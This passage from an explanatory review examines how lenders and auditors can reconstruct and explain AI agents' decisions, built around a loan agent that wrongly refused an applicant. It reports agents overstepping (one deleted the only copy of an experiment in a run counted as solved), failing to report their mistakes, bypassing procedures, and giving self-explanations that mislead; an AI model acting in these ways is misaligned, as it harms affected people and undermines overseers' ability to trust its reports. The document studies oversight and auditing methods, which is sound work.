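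The survey's main finding is that researchers keep little of the record needed to reconstruct an agent's decisions. Ren and colleagues looked for ten kinds of signal in work on trading agents, from data feeds and order execution to market conduct. Reasoning text and time-stamped inputs were the most common. Only a handful of studies recorded human interventions, linked orders to the intent behind them, used outside records, or reran decisions on identical inputs. The survey's test for reconstructing a decision requires five elements: time-stamped inputs, reasoning, the link from order to intent, the model's version and configuration, and human intervention. No study recorded more than three of these.

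A single coder assigned these codes, often from summaries of the papers, so the exact tally is provisional. The tally is also a poor guide to what trading firms keep, since a researcher testing forecasts has no reason to store approvals. It is more telling that only two of the studies dealt with audit, incident review or examination by a supervisor.

### Tracing one fault through many decisions

Once the auditor has traced the complaint to the income tool, they need to find out when the fault began and how many other applicants it affected. If the tool returned two employers for some applicants until early December and for none afterwards, an update around that time probably caused the fault.

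The auditor then lists every run since that date in which the agent called the tool and the application named more than one employer. Many of these decisions will be right anyway. If $P$ is the monthly payments, $I_{\text{tool}}$ the tool's figure and $I_{\text{true}}$ the real income, the fault turned an approval into a refusal only where

$$I_{\text{tool}} < \frac{P}{0.40} \le I_{\text{true}}$$

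With payments of €830, the middle term is the break-even income of €2,075:

| Tool's figure | Real income | Correct decision | Effect of the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| €1,900 | €2,600 | Approve | A wrong refusal |
| €1,900 | €2,000 | Refuse | None, since the ratio is still 41.5% |
| €2,200 | €2,900 | Approve | None, since the ratio already passes at 37.7% |

The lender doesn't know the real incomes, so it would have to start from the stated ones and ask those applicants for payslips.

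Memory makes this harder. If the agent had saved "income €1,900" to the applicant's profile, another agent might use the figure months later to set a credit-card limit, without calling the income tool. A search for runs that called the tool would miss that decision. Ren and colleagues give a fictional example. A false headline about NVIDIA enters an agent's news feed on day 1, and the agent stores the belief that the company's outlook is good. It buys shares on days 3 and 5, and a loss on day 9 prompts a review. If the log links the belief to the headline and both orders to the belief, the reviewer can find the two bad orders and leave a day 4 bond trade alone.

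That review began because the firm lost money. Ren and colleagues warn against relying on losses to trigger reviews, citing a study of attacks on trading agents in which the median successful attack caused no financial loss. The lender's position is worse, because a wrongly refused loan never shows up as a loss. If the applicant hadn't complained, nobody might have reviewed the decision.

It is unknown whether reviewers can do this kind of tracing reliably. Ren and colleagues found studies that measured the damage from a fault, but none that tested whether a reviewer could find the fault and every decision it affected. They suggest planting known faults, then counting how many affected decisions reviewers find and how many sound ones they wrongly flag.

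### Sampling many decisions

An auditor who isn't following up a known fault has to sample decisions. If a fault affects a share $p$ of decisions, a random sample of $n$ misses it with probability $(1-p)^n$. For a fault in one decision out of 100, a sample of 100 has a 37% chance of missing it. The auditor needs a sample of 299 to bring that below 5%.

Auditors can check far fewer decisions if they sample from the group where the fault occurs. Suppose a fault affects 1% of all decisions, and all the faulty ones are among the 5% of applicants who state two jobs. The fault then affects one in five of that group, and checking 14 decisions from it gives the same assurance as checking 299 from the whole population. This works only if the log stores the number of stated jobs in a searchable field. The auditor must also have thought of second jobs, so the lender should keep drawing a general random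 sample.

The sample should include approvals and runs that appeared to go well. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied 2,518 runs by agents doing software, computer and science tasks. In one run that counted as solved, the agent had freed disk space by deleting the only copy of a long-running experiment. Auditors probably can't rely on agents to report their own mistakes either, because in 38.5% of the study's runs with a mistake, the agent never noticed it.

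Even a good sample from one agent can miss a pattern that arises across several. Ren and colleagues cite simplified credit simulations in which every agent passed its own fairness check, but the agents together disadvantaged one group. A lender with separate agents for loans, cards and overdrafts should therefore also draw a sample across all three.

### Letting a model read the traces

Reading traces takes time. In *TRAIL*, a benchmark for finding errors in traces (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), human annotators needed 30–40 minutes per trace, though those traces are far longer than the loan run. Another model could read the traces instead, but its findings could be as unreliable as the agent's own account.

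Ren and colleagues propose a division of labour to prevent this, though nobody has tested it yet. Deterministic software keeps the records, runs the replays and reconciles the agent's figures with outside sources. A language model with read-only access sorts the cases, reconstructs timelines and drafts findings, citing a record for each. It should come from a different model family than the agent it audits, because models from the same family may share blind spots. A person reads the cited records as well as the model's summary before signing off. For the loan, the software would flag the difference between €1,900 and €2,600, and the model would draft the finding that the agent never resolved it.

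TRAIL gives some idea of how well models might do the job. It contains 148 traces of agents doing web research (tasks from the GAIA benchmark) or fixing software (SWE-bench). Annotators marked 841 errors in these traces by place and type. The strictest score, joint accuracy, credits a model only if it gets both the place and the type right. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the eight models tested in 2025, scored 18% on the research traces and 5% on the software traces. Three of the eight couldn't fit all the software traces into their context.

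Two later studies changed how the checker reads the trace. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (Madvil, Dym and colleagues, 2026) used a model to judge each step separately and added some checks on the whole run. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) introduced a checker that looks up small portions of the trace as needed and makes specific claims about them. Each claim counts only after a separate component has compared it with its source.

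| Study | Model and method | Research traces | Software traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deshpande and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro, whole trace at once | 18% | 5% |
| Madvil and colleagues | GPT-5.4, whole trace at once | 15% | 1% |
| Madvil and colleagues | GPT-5.4, step by step | 62% | 64% |
| Sanayei and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol, whole trace at once | 22% | 4% |
| Sanayei and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol, checking claims | 44% | 10% |

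The 64% and the 10% are not comparable. Madvil and colleagues measure the share of the checker's reports that match a marked error, whereas Sanayei and colleagues measure the share of marked errors that the checker found. A checker that reported one obvious error per trace and missed the rest could score very well on the first measure. The 10% is the relevant figure for an auditor who wants to know what the checker missed. Both teams also work for companies that were testing their own systems. Still, the comparisons within each study lead to the same conclusion, and a newer model reading the whole trace at once does hardly better than Gemini 2.5 Pro did in 2025.

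Some of the shortfall is due to inconsistent labels in TRAIL. Madvil and colleagues found a trace in which the agent made the same malformed tool call several times. The annotators had attached the error to the tool in two steps and to the model in the next two, so even a perfect checker would score below 100%.

Results on planted faults look much better. Sanayei and colleagues altered runs of a personal-assistant agent to contain 13 kinds of fault, and their checker caught 97% of the faults while flagging 2% of the unaltered runs. When faults are rare, however, these rates produce many false alarms. If 100 of 10,000 runs were faulty, the checker would flag 97 of them and 198 sound ones, so about two-thirds of its flags would be wrong. That may be acceptable for a first pass, since auditors would have to read only 295 traces instead of 10,000.

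Such a checker could probably detect the mismatch between the loan agent's two income figures. In one example, it correctly reports that a spending total of $1,147 in an agent's report doesn't match the $1,832.48 in the account data. But it was checking a written criterion that the two should match. The lender would have to write a similar one, such as "the agent resolved any difference between stated and retrieved income", before anyone knew that this was the problem.

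Finding where a run first went wrong is harder still. Rahman and colleagues tested six frontier models on this, and the best found the first mistake in 26.8% of software runs and 32.3% of computer-use runs. A small, four-billion-parameter model they trained on human labels did better than all six, which is encouraging for a lender with plenty of labelled cases. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) describes a method that came within five steps of the critical error in 72.8% of cases, close enough for an auditor to know where to start reading.

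### What the finance industry's control asks for

FINOS sets out four tiers of logging. Tier 0 keeps almost nothing and is for low-stakes work in which a data leak would be worse than a gap in the record. Tier 1 covers inputs, tool calls and outcomes, enough to reconstruct what happened but not why. Tier 2 also requires the agent to write out its reasoning before it calls a tool, with confidence scores and rejected alternatives where feasible. Tier 3 adds the full context of each decision, live monitoring and tamper-evident logs. The loan agent needs at least Tier 2, which is meant for customer-facing decisions. It arguably needs Tier 3, because it refuses loans without human approval.

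The requirement to record reasoning is the weakest part of the control. In *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) review experiments on reasoning text and conclude that it is an unreliable audit record. They expect compliance to depend more on reconstructing inputs, tool calls, approvals and outcomes. FINOS also asks firms to record the "decision trees" in an agent's reasoning, but a language model doesn't follow an explicit tree that could be logged, so a diagram of one would be another explanation that needs checking.

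Logged reasoning has some value as a lead. Text written before the tool call can't have been adjusted to fit the result, and an auditor can compare it with what the agent did next. If the loan agent had written that it would verify both jobs and then made only one call, the contradiction would be worth investigating. If it had written that the tool's figure always takes priority, the auditor could test that by rerunning the case with different figures.

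But the order of the tiers looks wrong. At Tier 2, a lender adds text in which the agent describes itself, but tamper-evident logging comes only at Tier 3, even though FINOS lists it among its general principles. Given the evidence ranking above, the lender should secure the Tier 1 records before adding that text. A provider that hides its model's reasoning is also a smaller obstacle than the control implies, because the lender loses the least reliable part of the record and keeps the inputs, tool results and approvals.

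A confidence score is useful only if the record has two more fields, one for the event the score refers to and one for what eventually happened. For the loan, the entry might read "85% that this applicant's income is below €2,075", and the lender would add the result once the payslips arrive.

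## Turning the record into a structured explanation

The loan agent's trace has only six entries, so an auditor could read it and explain the refusal within a few minutes. Other traces are far longer. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues, 2026) presents a pipeline for explaining traces, some of which exceed 250,000 tokens (words or parts of words) when combined with the instructions for explaining them. The pipeline first produces a structured report, which describes the run in fixed fields and points to the trace entry behind each statement. A language model then writes a plain-language explanation, called a narrative, from the report alone.

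### From trace to report

The pipeline first converts the trace into a standard form, whatever software the agent runs on. Each entry becomes a user query, a tool input, a tool output, a reflection (a note the agent wrote to itself), an error or a final response. The pipeline keeps tool inputs separate from tool outputs because the agent can write anything as an input, whereas the output comes from outside the agent.

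Next, a language model splits the user's goal $G$ into requirements $r_1, \dots, r_N$, each small enough to check on its own. Some cover the answer's content and others its format. Requirements about different things stay separate, so an application that names two jobs should lead to a separate check on each employer.

The model then works through the trace one step at a time. At step $t$, it gives each requirement $r$ three values, 1 for yes and 0 for no:

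- $\beta_t(r)$: whether the agent acts as if the requirement is met. The model infers this from the agent's next action, so $\beta_t(r) = f_\beta(a_{t+1}, r)$.
- $\epsilon_t^{\text{int}}(r)$: whether internal evidence supports it, meaning the agent's own notes or what it typed into a tool.
- $\epsilon_t^{\text{ext}}(r)$: whether external evidence supports it, meaning something a tool returned.

Fixed rules then check the model's work. A requirement's value is set to 1 only if it has a pointer to a trace entry that exists and is of the right type; otherwise it stays at 0. An optional check tests whether the entry implies the requirement. The loan case needs this check because without it, the tool's €1,900 could pass as evidence for any requirement about income.

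The three values determine a label, $\gamma_t(r)$, with no further judgement by the model:

| Acts as if met ($\beta$) | Internal evidence | External evidence | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Fully grounded |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | Self-grounded |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | Externally grounded |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Genuine gap |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | Ungrounded |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | Missed internal evidence |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | Missed external evidence |
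| 0 | 1 | 1 | Missed recognition |

In the top four rows, the agent's behaviour fits the evidence. In the bottom four, the agent either went ahead without evidence or failed to use evidence it had.

For a trace $\tau$ that ends at step $T$, the finished report is

$$\mathcal{X}(\tau) = \left(G, \{(a_t, \mathcal{O}_t, \Sigma_t, \delta_t, \Gamma_t)\}_{t=0}^{T}\right)$$

For each step, the report contains the action $a_t$, the observations $\mathcal{O}_t$, the state of every requirement $\Sigma_t$, the changes by the next step $\delta_t$, and the labels $\Gamma_t$. The model that writes the narrative receives only this report and has instructions to add nothing to it.

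### The second employer

Suppose one of the requirements for the loan is "income from all employers verified". At the step where the income tool returns €1,900, its row would be:

| Value | | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Acts as if met | 1 | The next action divides €830 by €1,900 |
| Internal evidence | 0 | The agent wrote nothing about the second job |
| External evidence | 0 | The tool's answer covers one employer |
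| Label | Ungrounded | |

The structured explanation labels this fault and shows where it is, whereas before the auditor could find it only by reading the inputs. The label depends on both the evidence and what the agent does next. If the agent had asked for payslips, the same missing evidence would be a genuine gap, and the auditor would have nothing to criticise.

But the result also depends on how the model words the requirement. If it had written "applicant's income obtained", the tool's output would satisfy the requirement, and the row would be externally grounded.

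The self-grounded label is also a problem. If the agent had written itself a note that €1,900 covered both jobs, the row would change from ungrounded to self-grounded, which counts as a match. Self-grounding is fine for the division, which anyone can repeat, but it is poor support for a claim about the applicant's employers, which an auditor should treat as unverified.

The labels also can't show conflicts. They show only whether a requirement has support, so the report would flag the unverified employer but not the disagreement between €2,600 and €1,900.

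### How well the reports match the traces

Vineis and colleagues tested the pipeline on 548 traces of agents using tools to answer questions. The traces came from three agent designs. One alternates between reasoning and tool calls, one makes a plan and revises it as it goes, and the third produced the research traces in the TRAIL benchmark.

For 32 of the traces, covering 12 questions, a person filled in the same fields by hand. A generated report's score is the share of requirements in this human reference, counted over all steps, that it got right. The pipeline's reports averaged 0.816. When Vineis and colleagues instead gave the same model the whole trace and asked it to fill in the fields in one go, its reports averaged 0.061, and 74% scored zero.

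This is a huge difference, but the metric, which Vineis and colleagues devised, exaggerates it by counting a requirement only if every detail is right, including the evidence pointers and the label. Readers were much less strict, judging 87% of the narratives based on the reports that scored 0.061 to be at least partly faithful to the trace.

It is also unclear which part of the pipeline helps, because Vineis and colleagues didn't test reading the trace one step at a time without the validation rules. Much of the gain may come from that step-by-step reading, which Madvil and colleagues' checker also did. The study also used a small model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and a stronger one might fill in the fields better in one go.

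The pipeline did worst on the TRAIL traces, at 0.644, compared with 0.842 and 0.904 for the other two designs. Those traces consist mostly of the agent's reasoning and don't show explicit calls to outside tools. The method probably works well only with a good record of tool results.

People and a model judge then rated the narratives. The table gives the share of positive ratings among the narratives that both rated, with the human figure first:

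| | From the pipeline's report | From the report filled in at one go | Straight from the trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 94% / 94% | 48% / 71% | 70% / 100% |
| Clearly written | 94% / 100% | 87% / 100% | 57% / 48% |
| Good overall | 97% / 91% | 55% / 68% | 22% / 83% |

Narratives written straight from the trace often looked complete, but people judged only 48% of them even partly faithful to it, compared with all of those from the pipeline. The comparison may even flatter direct prompting, because it failed to produce any narrative for 99 of the 548 traces after twenty attempts each. (Some of those traces were too long for the free plan that Vineis and colleagues were using.)

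The judge was far too lenient on the worst narratives. It approved 83% of those written straight from the trace, while people approved 22%, and it caught only 11 of the 33 narratives that people rated poor overall. It judged faithfulness better when it could compare the narratives with the pipeline's report, catching 14 of the 16 unfaithful ones. But the published percentages imply that it also flagged about twenty that people had accepted. The judge is therefore useful for deciding which narratives a person should read first, but it can't replace human review.

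All of this evidence comes from question answering, where the question usually makes the requirements clear. But nobody told the loan agent to verify every employer, so a model would have to infer that requirement from the application. At best, the pipeline's reports are trace-faithful, so they do not establish what happened inside the model.

### Decision records and arguments

Other formats require details that Vineis and colleagues' report leaves out, such as the options the agent rejected. In *Brain API*, Chernov (2026) proposes a "decision artifact" that records the goal, the versions of the policies that applied, the circumstances, the candidates, the chosen plan, the rejected alternatives with reasons, and the rationale for the choice. He compared ten such records with the logs of a conventional checker, which receives one proposal and accepts or rejects it. He could answer all six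 of his audit questions from the records, including what else the system had considered, but only two from the logs.

The result follows largely from the set-up, since a checker that receives only one proposal can't log alternatives. The prototype also stored only three of the seven contents in full. In Chernov's example, the rationale is the name of the winning option and a score. The list of alternatives is credible because his software generates the candidates and filters them before it chooses, whereas a free-form agent could invent such a list afterwards.

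The philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model of argument focuses on how a conclusion follows from its evidence. It has six parts, and for the loan they would be:

- Claim: the lender should refuse the loan.
- Grounds: payments would be €830 a month, and income is €1,900.
- Warrant, the rule that connects the grounds to the claim: the lender refuses loans that take payments above 40% of income.
- Backing, the support for that rule: the lender's instructions.
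- Qualifier, the strength or scope of the claim: provided that €1,900 is the whole income.
- Rebuttal, the condition under which the claim fails: the applicant has a second job that the tool missed.

This makes it easier to say exactly what is in dispute. The applicant accepts the warrant and challenges the grounds. *GroundWork* (Vink, Kim and colleagues, 2026) stores such arguments as a graph in which each type of link may connect only certain parts. A rebuttal, for example, can attack a claim, its grounds or its warrant, but not its backing. The language model can propose changes, but only a person can accept them.

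The four professionals who tried the system distinguished between the role a piece of evidence plays and its quality. In the loan case, €1,900 fits the "grounds" field equally well whether it comes from a payslip or an incomplete database. The format also has no field for what the agent did, so a perfect Toulmin argument could justify the refusal without explaining it.

Safety engineers use a related structure, the assurance case, to argue that a whole system is fit for use. According to the ICO's *Annexe 5*, an assurance case starts from a goal and sets out the claims that must hold for the system to meet it. Arguments connect each claim to evidence, and the writer states the context and assumptions. For the lender, the goal might be that the agent refuses only loans that break the 40% rule, and one claim would be that its income figures are complete. The evidence could be a comparison of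 the tool's answers with several hundred payslips.

The person affected can get a summary while auditors get the full case. But an assurance case is about the system, and *DEMM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of evidence about agents, places the evidence for individual decisions one layer below the assurance case. The lender could have a convincing case that its tool finds 98% of employers and still have wrongly refused this applicant. If auditors found repeated refusals with a missing employer, that pattern would undermine the system-level claim that the income figures are complete.

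### Tables of options and criteria

A table of options and criteria shows the trade-offs behind a choice. Each criterion gets a weight, each option gets a score on each criterion, and the option with the highest weighted total wins. With invented scores out of 10, the loan might look like this:

| Option | Keeps to the limit | Rests on confirmed facts | Gives a quick answer | Total with weights 5, 4, 1 | Total with weights 5, 1, 4 |
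|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 10 | 2 | 10 | 68 | 92 |
| Approve | 0 | 2 | 10 | 18 | 42 |
| Ask for payslips | 10 | 9 | 3 | 89 | 71 |

With this format, the agent would have considered asking for payslips, if the model had listed that option. But the agent's choice depends on the weights. If confirmed facts have a much higher weight than speed, the agent asks for payslips, and if the two weights are swapped, it refuses. An auditor should therefore check who set the weights and whether they were fixed before the agent saw the case.

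In *What If Chain-of-Thought Is Not Enough?*, Jansen (2026) trained models of five sizes to reason in such tables and checked their arithmetic on 100 questions. The smallest model (0.8 billion parameters) got every calculation right in 2 of the tables, and the largest (27 billion) did so in 95. Ordinary software could do the multiplication perfectly, so there is little reason to accept errors in even five tables out of 100.

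Even when software does the arithmetic, the inputs a model supplies can be unreliable. Pehlke and Jansen (2025), in *LLM Driven Processes to Foster Explainable AI*, had a model choose the factors in a logistics problem and score how they affect one another, then used ordinary software for the analysis. Over 100 runs, the model's factors matched an average of 55.5% of the 26 factors in a study by human analysts. Every step was open to inspection, but much of the content differed from what the analysts had used.

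### Rules and trees that make the decision

When a free-form agent makes a decision, a report explaining that decision can be wrong. Developers can reduce this risk by using a readable procedure to make the decision, because the procedure's steps are then the explanation.

Grari, Arni and colleagues (2025), in *ACT*, built the Agentic Classification Tree, which sorts texts into two classes by asking a series of yes/no questions. A language model answers each question, and the answer determines the next one. The questions come from training examples. At each point in the tree, the method starts with a generic question, uses it to divide the examples into two groups, and measures how mixed they are with the Gini impurity

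$$1 - \sum_k p_k^2$$

where $p_k$ is the share of class $k$ in a group. The impurity is 0 if a group contains only one class and 0.5 if it is an even mixture of two. A model looks at the misclassified examples and rewrites the question, and after several rounds the method keeps the question that gave the purest groups.

The table shows accuracy averaged over four small language models, using the better of two tree settings for each task. DSPy optimises an ordinary prompt by adding worked examples, and RuleFit learns if-then rules about word frequencies without using a language model.

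| Task | DSPy | Classification tree | RuleFit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuberculosis from symptoms | 65.1% | 72.8% | 80.2% |
| Spam | 97.2% | 99.0% | 97.0% |
| Attempts to get round a model's safety rules | 90.4% | 93.4% | 96.8% |
| Bank customers who leave | 54.1% | 65.2% | 63.0% |
| Film reviews | 95.2% | 95.1% | 75.2% |

On these tasks, the readable tree is at worst slightly less accurate than free-form prompting, and often more accurate. RuleFit beats it on two of the five tasks, but RuleFit's rules, such as a threshold on the frequency of "nasal", are hard for a patient or doctor to interpret. The tuberculosis trees needed only about three questions per decision. Because the questions are in plain language, Grari and colleagues could also compare the symptoms in them with those in medical sources. Five symptoms appeared in both, but the trees left out four that the sources list, including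 chest pain.

The path through the tree shows which answers led to the decision, but not why the model gave them. Suppose a lender's tree includes the question "Does the file cover every employer the applicant named?" and the model wrongly answers yes. The decision would still be wrong, but the applicant would know which answer to challenge.

*LLM-AR* (Chen, Ternasky and colleagues, 2025) removed the language model from the final decision, which was to predict whether a start-up founder would succeed. The language model wrote if-then rules, each with a probability. The system then corrected the rules using statistics from past cases, and a logic program called ProbLog applied them. Of the founders the system picked, 59.5% succeeded, compared with 10% of all founders in the dataset. It found only 8.7% of the successful founders because Chen and colleagues had tuned it to avoid bad investments.

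When GPT-4o mini applied the written rules in place of ProbLog, 46.2% of its picks succeeded and it found 12.0% of the successes. Chen and colleagues optimised a combined score that gives much more weight to the first figure than the second. On that score, GPT-4o mini reached 39.5% with the rules and 37.8% without them, while ProbLog reached 41.6%. In this experiment, readable rules didn't reduce performance, but their advantage over GPT-4o mini alone was modest.

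A decision made by an explicit rule is also only as reliable as the rule's inputs. Some inputs in the founder data are scores for qualities such as perseverance, and a reader can follow the rule perfectly without knowing whether a score is fair. The loan refusal has the same weakness, since its final step was already an explicit rule.

### The price of a fixed procedure

Most agents can't run entirely on rules because they have to read documents and deal with unexpected results, but developers can still constrain the order of the work. In *One Step at a Time*, Schabert and Peters (2026) gave agents the same business procedures either all at once in the instructions or one step at a time from a server that released the next step only after the agent reported the last one complete. They ran 15,475 trials with four models.

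When the instructions contained the whole procedure, agents sometimes reached the right answer without following it. In a task about checking business customers, 31–49% of each model's correct answers came from runs that bypassed the procedure. Giving agents the procedure one step at a time cut this share to 0–8%. Across all tasks, it also raised the share of runs that called at least half of the expected tools from 76–95% to 95–99%.

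The smallest model also became more accurate, gaining 6.5 percentage points on answers that followed the procedure. The three larger models lost between 2.5 and 4.7 points of overall accuracy. Schabert and Peters attribute this loss to the agent's inability to look ahead or correct a mistake in the procedure. The loss was largest on tasks with many branches.

The adherence figures are weaker under a stricter test. When a run counts as following the procedure only if it calls every expected tool, two of the larger models did worse with step-by-step delivery, falling from 87% to 84% and from 89% to 83%. Some of the improvement in adherence is also automatic, because the server withholds each step until the agent reports on the previous one.

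A lender may accept a loss of a few points in return for knowing which checks took place. A fixed procedure with the step "compare the stated income with the tool's figure, and ask for payslips if they differ" would have prevented this refusal, but somebody has to think of that step. Without it, the agent would keep refusing similar applicants. Each refusal would be easy to follow, but the agent would lose whatever chance a freer agent had of noticing the second job.

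*Omni-Decision* (2026) describes a compromise in which the agent chooses its own steps but keeps a ledger of open questions, established facts, sourced evidence and contradictions, and can't answer until every contradiction is resolved. If the loan agent had entered €2,600 and €1,900 as a contradiction, it would have had to resolve it before refusing the loan. The ledger also gives the auditor a record from the time of the decision instead of a reconstruction. But the agent has to notice the contradiction first, so the lender would still need a software check on the two figures.

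### A sample record for the refused loan

The record below takes its pointers and labels from Vineis and colleagues, its rejected options from decision records, and its reversal condition from Toulmin's rebuttal. It adds a field for conflicting evidence. The entry numbers refer to the trace: the instructions (1), the application (2), the call to the income tool (3), the tool's result (4), the division (5) and the refusal (6). The last column distinguishes between what the log shows, what the agent claimed and what somebody worked out later.

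| Field | Content | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Refused a loan of €12,000 | Logged, 6 |
| Rule applied | Total debt payments may not exceed 40% of income | Logged, 1 |
| Evidence used | Payments of €830 a month; income of €1,900; ratio of 43.7% | Logged, 4 and 5 |
| Conflicting evidence | The application states €2,600 from two jobs; the tool returned €1,900 from one employer. The agent did not resolve this | Logged, 2 and 4 |
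| Requirement: income from all employers verified | Ungrounded | Inferred from 4 and 5 |
| Requirement: ratio compared with the limit | Self-grounded; the auditor repeated the division and it is correct | Inferred from 5 and 6 |
| Main assumption | €1,900 is the applicant's whole income | Inferred from 5 |
| Options not considered | No sign that the agent considered asking for payslips, trying another tool or referring the case | No entry found |
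| Human approval | None | Execution record |
| Confidence | 85%; the agent did not state what this refers to | Agent's claim, 6 |
| Reversal condition | Confirmed income of at least €2,075 a month, with payments unchanged | Calculated from 1 and 5; not yet tested by a rerun |
| Permissions and versions | Link to the execution record | Execution record |
| Later outcome | Open until the applicant sends payslips | To be added |

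## Testing whether an explanation predicts the agent's behaviour

According to the record of the refused loan, the agent would have approved it at an income of €2,075 a month. That figure comes from arithmetic, and nobody has yet checked whether the agent would actually approve the loan at that income. If the record contains the agent's real criteria, people who have read it should predict the agent's decisions in similar cases better than people who haven't. Researchers call this property simulatability.

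An explanation can do well on this test even if the criteria it describes are bad. *Self-CTRL* (2026) gives the example of a model that refuses prompts if and only if they contain the word "bomb". That is a poor rule, but a reader who knows it can predict that the model will refuse a question about bath bombs and answer one about grenades.

### The procedure and the formula

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured simulatability in four steps:

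1. A model answers a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer.
2. The testers pick a counterfactual, here a similar patient who differs in one or two respects.
3. A second model, the predictor, sees the first patient, the first model's answer and the new patient. It predicts the first model's answer for the new patient, once without the explanation and once with it.
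4. The first model answers for the new patient, which shows whether each prediction was right.

The prediction without the explanation is essential, because the first answer alone often gives the second one away. The score, normalised simulatability gain, is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

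If accuracy rises from 0.70 to 0.79, the gain is 0.09 out of a possible 0.30, so the score is 0.30. A score of 1 means the explanation makes prediction perfect, and a negative score means predictors do better without it. Scores become unstable when predictors are already accurate without the explanation. A rise from 0.95 to 0.97 gives a high score of 0.40, but could result from only a handful of cases.

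### Eighteen models explain themselves

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets, covering subjects such as diabetes, staff turnover and moral dilemmas. Five models acted as predictors. Explanations from every one of the 18 models helped, with scores from 11% to 37%. Some of the results were:

| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Score |
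|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | 36.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% |

The best explanations removed about a third of the predictors' errors, but predictions were still wrong in nearly one case out of five. Very small models explained themselves worst. Beyond that, size made no clear difference, and the top score went to a small open model. (All of these models are now at least a generation old.)

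Some of the remaining errors were unavoidable, because a model may not answer the same question the same way each time. Mayne and colleagues calculated that an ideal predictor, which always gave the model's most common answer, would score 78% for Qwen 3 32B and 91% for Gemma 3 27B. The actual scores were 36% and 35%, so inconsistency explains only a minority of the remaining errors for these two models.

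In the Qwen 3 family, the explanation written for the user helped predictors more than the model's reasoning text did, although the reasoning text was five times as long. Explanations also helped more when the model stated high confidence, even though its high-confidence answers were no more accurate than the rest.

### Does a model know something about itself that others don't?

Any plausible explanation might help a predictor, even one from another model. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The self-explanations helped more in all five families, even when the replacements came from stronger models. The researchers concluded that models have some privileged knowledge of how they decide.

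Self-explanations have a real but small advantage over explanations from models outside the family. For the GPT-5 family, self-explanations scored 35.9% and outside explanations 31.7%. In every family, outside explanations produced roughly nine-tenths of the gain or more, so most of what helped the predictors was available to any competent model that saw the question and the answer.

Part of the gain may not depend on what the explanation says about the criteria. Without explanations, predictors expected the model's answer to change too often. When it stayed the same, they wrongly predicted a different one in 17–39% of cases. Explanations cut this to 12–20%, but any firm argument for the original answer could have some of that effect.

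A later study found no sign of privileged knowledge. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) trained two small models to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own behaviour and each other's. Neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model predicted it. The test and the models differed from those in the earlier study, so this result doesn't refute the earlier finding. But a lender shouldn't assume that the agent is the best available source on its own decisions.

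### Explanations that mislead

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors get the new case wrong after reading it. This happened in about 6–15% of cases, with most of the larger models at around 7%. The label is a little harsh, since the definition can include cases the predictors would have got wrong without the explanation.

In one example, a self-driving car's brakes fail, and it can either continue into a barrier, killing the four men in the car, or swerve and kill four women crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 chose to continue and explained that staying on course is generally preferable to swerving into pedestrians. Mayne and colleagues then swapped the sexes, so that continuing would kill the women and swerving would kill the men. The stated principle still applied, but GPT-5.2 chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 did the same.

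In another example, closer to the loan case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white, never-married manager earned over $50,000 and said that her occupation was the main reason. Its prediction flipped when her description was changed to Black and divorced, though its long explanation had mentioned neither race nor marital status. Since both details changed at once, we can't tell which of them mattered.

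Across the income dataset, explanations were no more likely to mislead when race or sex changed than when they didn't. They misled most often when education or occupation changed, which suggests that models mostly struggle to describe how they use relevant facts. That is reassuring about deliberate concealment, but an average over thousands of cases does little to protect an applicant whose case is an exception. Scores also varied widely by subject, from 43% on diabetes to 6% on the moral dilemmas, where every Gemma 3 model's explanations made predictions worse.

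### Choosing the nearby cases

The result of a simulatability test depends heavily on which counterfactuals the testers choose. If the lender asked about incomes of €500 and €10,000, nearly everyone would predict the agent's decisions correctly without an explanation, so even a perfect explanation could barely improve their accuracy. Incomes just below and just above €2,075 are much more informative, because a reader needs the 40% rule to predict that the agent will treat them differently.

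A test case can also differ too much from the original for the explanation to help a reader predict the model's answer. In one earlier study, a model's explanation for why a hummingbird is heavier than a pea compared their weights. The follow-up question was whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, and a reader could predict the model's answer only by knowing what weight it would give for a dollar bill. Other methods change one detail at a time and produce impossible people, such as a patient in her thirties who reached menopause after 40. Mayne and colleagues avoided this by taking their counterfactuals from real records that differed in at most two features. In a separate check, scores fell as the cases became less similar.

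Another problem arises when the predictor can solve the task itself. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict the output of text classifiers, such as one that infers a person's profession from a biography. On several datasets, a predictor that had seen only the task and the possible labels predicted the classifier's output correctly more than 70% of the time. Explanations added little, possibly because the predictor was solving the task instead of simulating the classifier.

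Hiding the labels behind names like "Class_1" doesn't fix this. Poché and colleagues tried a dummy explanation that revealed which real label each name stood for. It contained nothing about how the classifier worked, but it beat every genuine method. They recommend including such a dummy in every test, using several predictors, and giving extra weight to cases the classifier gets wrong. For the lender, that means testing the agent's odd decisions, because any model with general knowledge of lending will predict a refusal when debts take up most of an income, with or without an explanation.

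### When people make the predictions

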